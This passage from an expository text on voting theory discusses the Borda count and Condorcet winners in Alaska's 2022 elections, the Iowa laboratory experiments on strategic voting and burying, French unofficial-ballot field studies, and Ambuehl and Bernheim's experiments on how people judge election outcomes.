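Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that voters might have ranked the candidates differently under a points system, but they expect this to have little effect on how often the Borda count fails to elect a Condorcet winner. I doubt this, because ranking a second choice can hurt the first under the Borda count, as members of the French Institute discovered. Voters don't face that risk under instant-runoff voting, where the second choice counts only after the first has been eliminated. In over a fifth of the 421 elections, some group of voters could have changed the averaged result in their favour by leaving names off their ballots. The 3.1% figure therefore describes the Borda count applied to instant-runoff ballots, and the rule's failure rate in actual use could be higher or lower.

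Blank places on ballots are a problem even when nobody votes strategically. McCune and Wilson reduced each of 1,128 Scottish council elections to three candidates and counted how often instant-runoff voting elects the candidate with the lowest Borda total. This happens in four elections if unranked candidates share the remaining points equally, in 17 if the blanks are filled in by copying voters with the same first choice, and in 57 if each unranked candidate receives as many points as a second place. Most of these elections filled several seats at once, so parties often ran more than one candidate, which they might not have done for a single seat.

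Candidates also consider the voting rule when deciding whether to run and how to campaign. Under Alaska's new system, two Republicans had less reason to fear splitting the vote than they would have had under plurality. One can recount the August ballots by plurality, but a real plurality election might have had only one of them on the ballot.

Voters' rankings can also change considerably between elections held under the same rule. Peltola, Palin and Begich ran against each other again in Alaska's regular election in November 2022, and *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) compares the two sets of ballots. The share of Begich's supporters who ranked Peltola above Palin fell from 29% to 12%, and the share of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62% to 42%. Peltola won again, this time as the Condorcet winner.

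## Laboratory and field experiments on voting rules

Borda and Condorcet assumed that the voters in their invented elections wrote down their real opinions, and that readers of the ballots would see who ought to win. Researchers have since tested the first assumption by paying people to vote in experiments, and the second by asking people to choose on behalf of others.

### A split majority with money at stake

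Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, recreated Borda's split majority with students at the University of Iowa. They divided the students into groups of 14 and paid each voter according to who won:

| Voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
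| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue loses to Orange and to Green by 8 to 6 and is therefore the Condorcet loser. But if everyone votes for their favourite under plurality, Blue wins with 6 votes to 4 and 4. All the voters saw this table but did not know which of the others had which preferences. Each group held eight elections under one rule, and the experimenters then reshuffled the voters and relabelled the candidates. In half of the sessions, a non-binding poll came before each election. There were 288 elections in all.

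The table shows how often Blue won, counting a two-way tie for first place as half a win and a three-way tie as a third of a win.

| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% |
| Approval voting | 19% | 15% |
| Borda count | 10% | 11% |

If everyone had voted honestly, Blue would have won every plurality election and no Borda election. But Orange's supporters earn 40 cents less if Green wins than if Orange does, and 130 cents less if Blue wins, so they have good reason to vote for Green if Green looks more likely to beat Blue. The eight majority voters gave more than a third of their plurality votes to their second choice. Borda was therefore right that plurality is more dangerous than his own rule, but he overestimated the danger because he did not allow for voters who abandon their favourite.

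They had difficulty deciding which of the two candidates to unite behind. Earlier results and polls helped. In 44 of the 48 polls before plurality elections, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other, and that candidate then won or tied for first in 41 of those elections. In the other four polls, Orange and Green were level, and Blue won three of the elections that followed and tied for first in the fourth. Two groups took turns, electing Orange in one round and Green in the next.

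*An experiment on coordination in multi-candidate elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and Rietz, 1993), an earlier study of plurality, also found that polls make the Condorcet loser win less often. A shared voting history and the order of names on the ballot helped the majority coordinate too. Such information can decide who wins, but a list of rankings like Borda's does not include it.

The 288 elections are weaker evidence that Blue's chances depend on the rule than 288 independent elections would be, because the same people voted repeatedly and there were only two sessions for each rule. Blue won more often in both plurality sessions than in either approval session, and more often in both approval sessions than in either Borda session. If the rule made no difference, the six sessions would still separate by rule without overlap, in some order of the three rules, one time in 15.

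### How much burying a Borda election can take

In the Borda sessions, voters gave two points to one candidate and one point to another. If everyone votes honestly, Blue gets 12 points from its six supporters. Orange and Green together get 30, or 15 each if Blue's supporters split their single points equally between them.

An Orange supporter can bury Green by giving the single point to Blue instead. If one Orange supporter and one Green supporter do this, all three candidates have 14 points. If one more of the eight majority voters joins them, Blue wins. Each majority voter would prefer to be one of the two who bury.

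Majority voters buried their rival on 19% of ballots without polls and 14% with polls, or about 1.5 and 1.1 voters per election on average. They ranked the candidates honestly on roughly three-quarters of their ballots. The races were close, as the experimenters' theory of strategic voting had predicted. Without polls, the first-, second- and third-place candidates averaged 39%, 33% and 28% of the points, compared with 52%, 38% and 10% of the votes under plurality.

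Burying was also more common when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election, so the voters evidently saw the risk of electing Blue. This makes the restriction to "honest men" look less severe than it did at the French Institute, since people whose pay depended on the winner usually avoided electing the candidate they liked least. But they knew everyone's payoffs and had several rounds to learn. Voters in a single election among strangers would find it much harder to judge how many others plan to bury.

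Polls were less useful here than under plurality because voters had a reason to mislead one another. Blue's supporters abstained from more than two-thirds of the polls to make Blue look harmless, so that the majority voters would bury each other's candidates. Blue led nine polls but won or tied for first in only one of the elections that followed.

Under approval voting, the majority voters had to decide whether to approve their second choice as well as their favourite. If none do, Blue wins by 6 votes to 4 and 4. If all do, Orange and Green tie at 8 votes to Blue's 6. For an Orange supporter, approving Green can turn a near-tie between Green and Blue into a gain of 90 cents, or a near-tie between Orange and Green into a loss of 40 cents. It is therefore worthwhile if

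90 × *p*(Green and Blue nearly tie) > 40 × *p*(Orange and Green nearly tie),

which means that the first near-tie must be more than four-ninths as likely as the second. Majority voters approved both candidates on 46% of ballots without polls and 37% with polls. They did so more often when Blue had led the previous poll or election.

Both ballots are honest, since neither approves a candidate while leaving out one the voter prefers. But Blue can win with one ballot and lose with the other, so a complete list of honest rankings does not determine the result of approval voting.

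### Voters under four rules

Whether people vote strategically also depends on how hard the best strategy is to work out. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues placed candidates and voters on a left-to-right line, so majority cycles could not occur. A theory of rational, self-interested voting predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where voters relied on simple rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote, which works like instant-runoff voting when there is one seat, they voted honestly.

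An earlier version of the study, *Sincere, strategic, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, reports that approval voting elected the Condorcet winner, while the results of one-round and two-round elections depended heavily on what happened in previous rounds.

The honest voting under the single transferable vote gives some support to Fox and Bruyns's treatment of instant-runoff ballots as real preferences, but it does not show that people would rank candidates the same way under the Borda count. The Iowa students had a simpler choice, with only three candidates, and still buried a rival on up to a fifth of the majority's ballots.

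### Unofficial ballots in French polling stations

Students in laboratory experiments prefer one colour to another only because the experimenters pay them to. French researchers have avoided this problem by asking voters at real elections to fill in a second, unofficial ballot. During the first round of the 2002 presidential election, Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tested approval voting at five polling stations in Orsay, near Paris, and one in the village of Gy-les-Nonains. More than three-quarters of the voters at these stations took part.

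Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki returned to Orsay for the 2007 election and asked voters at three polling stations to grade all 12 candidates. About three-quarters took part. The official count at these stations put Ségolène Royal first, Nicolas Sarkozy second and François Bayrou third. Under the grading method, which compares the candidates' median grades, Bayrou came first, followed by Royal and Sarkozy. National polls suggested that Bayrou would have beaten either of the others in a runoff, but he did not reach the second round.

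The experiments show that ordinary voters can handle these ballots and that the ballot can change the order of the leading candidates. They are less reliable for estimating how a whole electorate would vote, because participation was voluntary. If three-quarters of voters take part and half of them approve a candidate, support among all voters could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. Researchers can use the official result to give more weight to supporters of candidates whose voters often declined, but they must then assume that the supporters who declined would have filled in the second ballot like those who took part.

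The unofficial ballot also elected nobody, so voters had little reason to exaggerate their opinions or mark down their favourite's rivals. The experiments therefore cannot show whether voters would answer as honestly if the ballot counted. The candidates had campaigned for votes under the official rule, not the one being tested.

### Choosing for five other people

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) tested whether people agree about which option should win. They showed 405 students in Zurich how five workers ranked different ways of dividing five online jobs among themselves, and asked which division would be best for the group. The jobs included labelling images and filtering hate speech. One student in four was matched with a real group, and any set of rankings the student saw might be that group's.

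The students saw each option only as an abstract symbol, so they could not overrule a worker's ranking with their own opinion of the options. The workers had no reason to vote strategically by misreporting their preferences, so the students only had to decide what to do with five honest rankings.

Five people can rank three options in 42 different ways, ignoring the names of the options. Ambuehl and Bernheim used the 17 profiles that best distinguish between voting rules. In each of the five profiles below, A is the first choice of a majority and therefore the Condorcet winner. The options are relabelled to make the profiles easier to compare.

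| Rankings | Borda points (A, B, C) | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ABC, 2 BCA | 6, 7, 2 | 13% | 86% |
| 3 ABC, 1 BAC, 1 BCA | 7, 7, 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 ABC, 2 CBA | 6, 5, 4 | 38% | 61% |
| 4 ABC, 1 CBA | 8, 5, 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 2 ABC, 1 ACB, 2 CBA | 6, 4, 5 | 72% | 25% |

In the first profile, a majority's first choice loses under the Borda count. Supporters of pairwise majorities use such profiles as counterexamples to the Borda count, but 86% of the students agreed with its result.

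The students did not always choose the Borda winner, though. In the third profile, the Borda count and the pairwise rule both elect A, yet 61% chose B, whom nobody ranks first or last. In the last profile, B loses to both A and C by 3 to 2 and has the fewest Borda points, but a quarter of the students still chose B. B is last on only one ballot, while A and C are each last on two. Few requirements seem harder to reject than "never elect a Condorcet loser", yet the students who chose B violated it even though they could see all the rankings.

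Borda's own objection to plurality was not part of the test, because with three options it needs at least seven voters.

### Points or pairwise majorities?

Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student with the rule that best fitted all 17 choices. For 62.5% of students, this was a scoring rule that values a second place at more than half of a first, and so puts more weight on avoiding last places than the Borda count does. The two most common rules were the Borda count and one close to antiplurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places. The pairwise rule was the best fit for fewer than 5% of students, or 10.6% if any way of resolving majority cycles is allowed, and plurality was the best fit for 1%.

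The assigned rules fit the students' choices well. Forty-two percent of the students followed their rule on all 17 profiles, and the average student departed from it less often than if they had chosen at random on two profiles and followed the rule on the rest.

A profile with four options creates a sharper conflict between points and pairwise majorities. Two people rank the options ABCD, and the other three rank them BACD, BCDA and CDAB respectively. A beats every other option by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. A and B each have two first places and one last place, but B has two second places while A has one second and one third. Any scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for third therefore puts B ahead of A. Condorcet's example of the same conflict used 81 voters. In the five-voter profile, 69% of the students chose B and about 20% chose A. Only 12% chose the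 Condorcet winner both in this profile and in a second one of the same kind.

Ambuehl and Bernheim also tested Condorcet's complaint that votes about Jack should not decide between Peter and Paul. In the second profile in the table, three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. The experimenters removed C in two ways:

| What the students saw | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| C available | 37% | 63% |
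| C unavailable but still in the rankings | 43% | 57% |
| C removed from the rankings too | 99% | 1% |

Almost everyone followed the majority when there were only two options, A and B. But most of the same people overruled the majority when they could see where voters ranked a third option, C, even if nobody could choose C. They treated C's position as information about A and B, and so did not accept independence of irrelevant alternatives.

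Dummett and Maskin would expect this, because they interpret such positions as a sign of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Ambuehl and Bernheim looked for direct evidence by asking the students how much workers would need to be paid to do their first-, second- and third-choice jobs. They asked similar questions about a second task, in which the students directed a donation to a Swiss political party on behalf of five citizens. Students who thought people valued their second choice almost as much as their first tended to give second places more weight, but the relationship was modest, and it was not statistically significant for the job assignments alone. Each student gave second places fairly similar weight for jobs and for parties, even though the student's estimates of value for the two were unrelated. People therefore seem to care about ranks for their own sake as well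 as for what they indicate about strength of preference.

The result does not seem to be limited to Swiss students. Ambuehl and Bernheim repeated a shorter version with 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who chose charities for other people. Only 8% of the Americans and 6% of the Swedes picked the Condorcet winner in both of the four-option profiles designed to test this. A revised version of the study, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), again concludes that most people care more about preventing last choices than about granting first choices. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (2023), Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues found that German legislators do too, and that the public largely shares their view.

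### Is popular judgement evidence for a rule?

One reason to consider the public's judgements about voting rules is that the public has to live with the rule. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention the argument that policymakers in a representative democracy should defer to citizens' judgements about how to combine preferences. Counterexamples also depend on such judgements. Anyone who uses three ABC and two BCA ballots as a counterexample to the Borda count expects readers to find B's victory wrong. If 86% of people choose B themselves, critics of the Borda count can still object to B's victory but can't call it obviously wrong.

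The opposite view is that the number of people who hold an opinion is not a reason to accept it, and that settling a dispute about majority rule by majority opinion would be circular. Risse's test for a counterexample is whether the result still looks wrong to someone who has considered the case for the rule. The students had heard no such case, and no more than 3% of those asked could name the Borda rule, Condorcet's paradox or Arrow's theorem.

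The judgements also depend on the setting. When the students chose political parties instead of jobs, the share who valued a second place at more than half of a first was about 14 percentage points lower. Avoiding last places is an attractive aim when each one means that a worker gets an unwanted job. It is less clear that this aim should decide who governs, or that people who accept a compromise for five workers would accept one for a country. In the American and Swedish samples, 80% said that a compromise candidate whom nobody loves or hates represents the will of the citizens better than a polarising one, but this was a hypothetical question with no rankings to examine.

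Even a reliable judgement about which result is best does not establish which rule is best, because voters may not rank candidates honestly. If officials counted last places, voters would have good reason to put their favourite's strongest rival last, as members of the French Institute did under the Borda count. Ambuehl and Bernheim deliberately excluded this problem to learn which result people consider best when the rankings are honest.

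People may also answer differently when asked about rules instead of results. When the voting theorists in Normandy chose a rule for electing a mayor, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, which always elect the Condorcet winner, each got about twice as many votes as the Borda count. The theorists also had to consider strategy and simplicity, and they knew far more about voting rules than the students did. Ambuehl and Bernheim had good reason to ask about results, because someone may like a rule's description and reject the rule after seeing whom it elects. Asking people which general requirements they accept would not avoid the difficulty, because by Arrow's theorem they may accept a set that no rule can satisfy.
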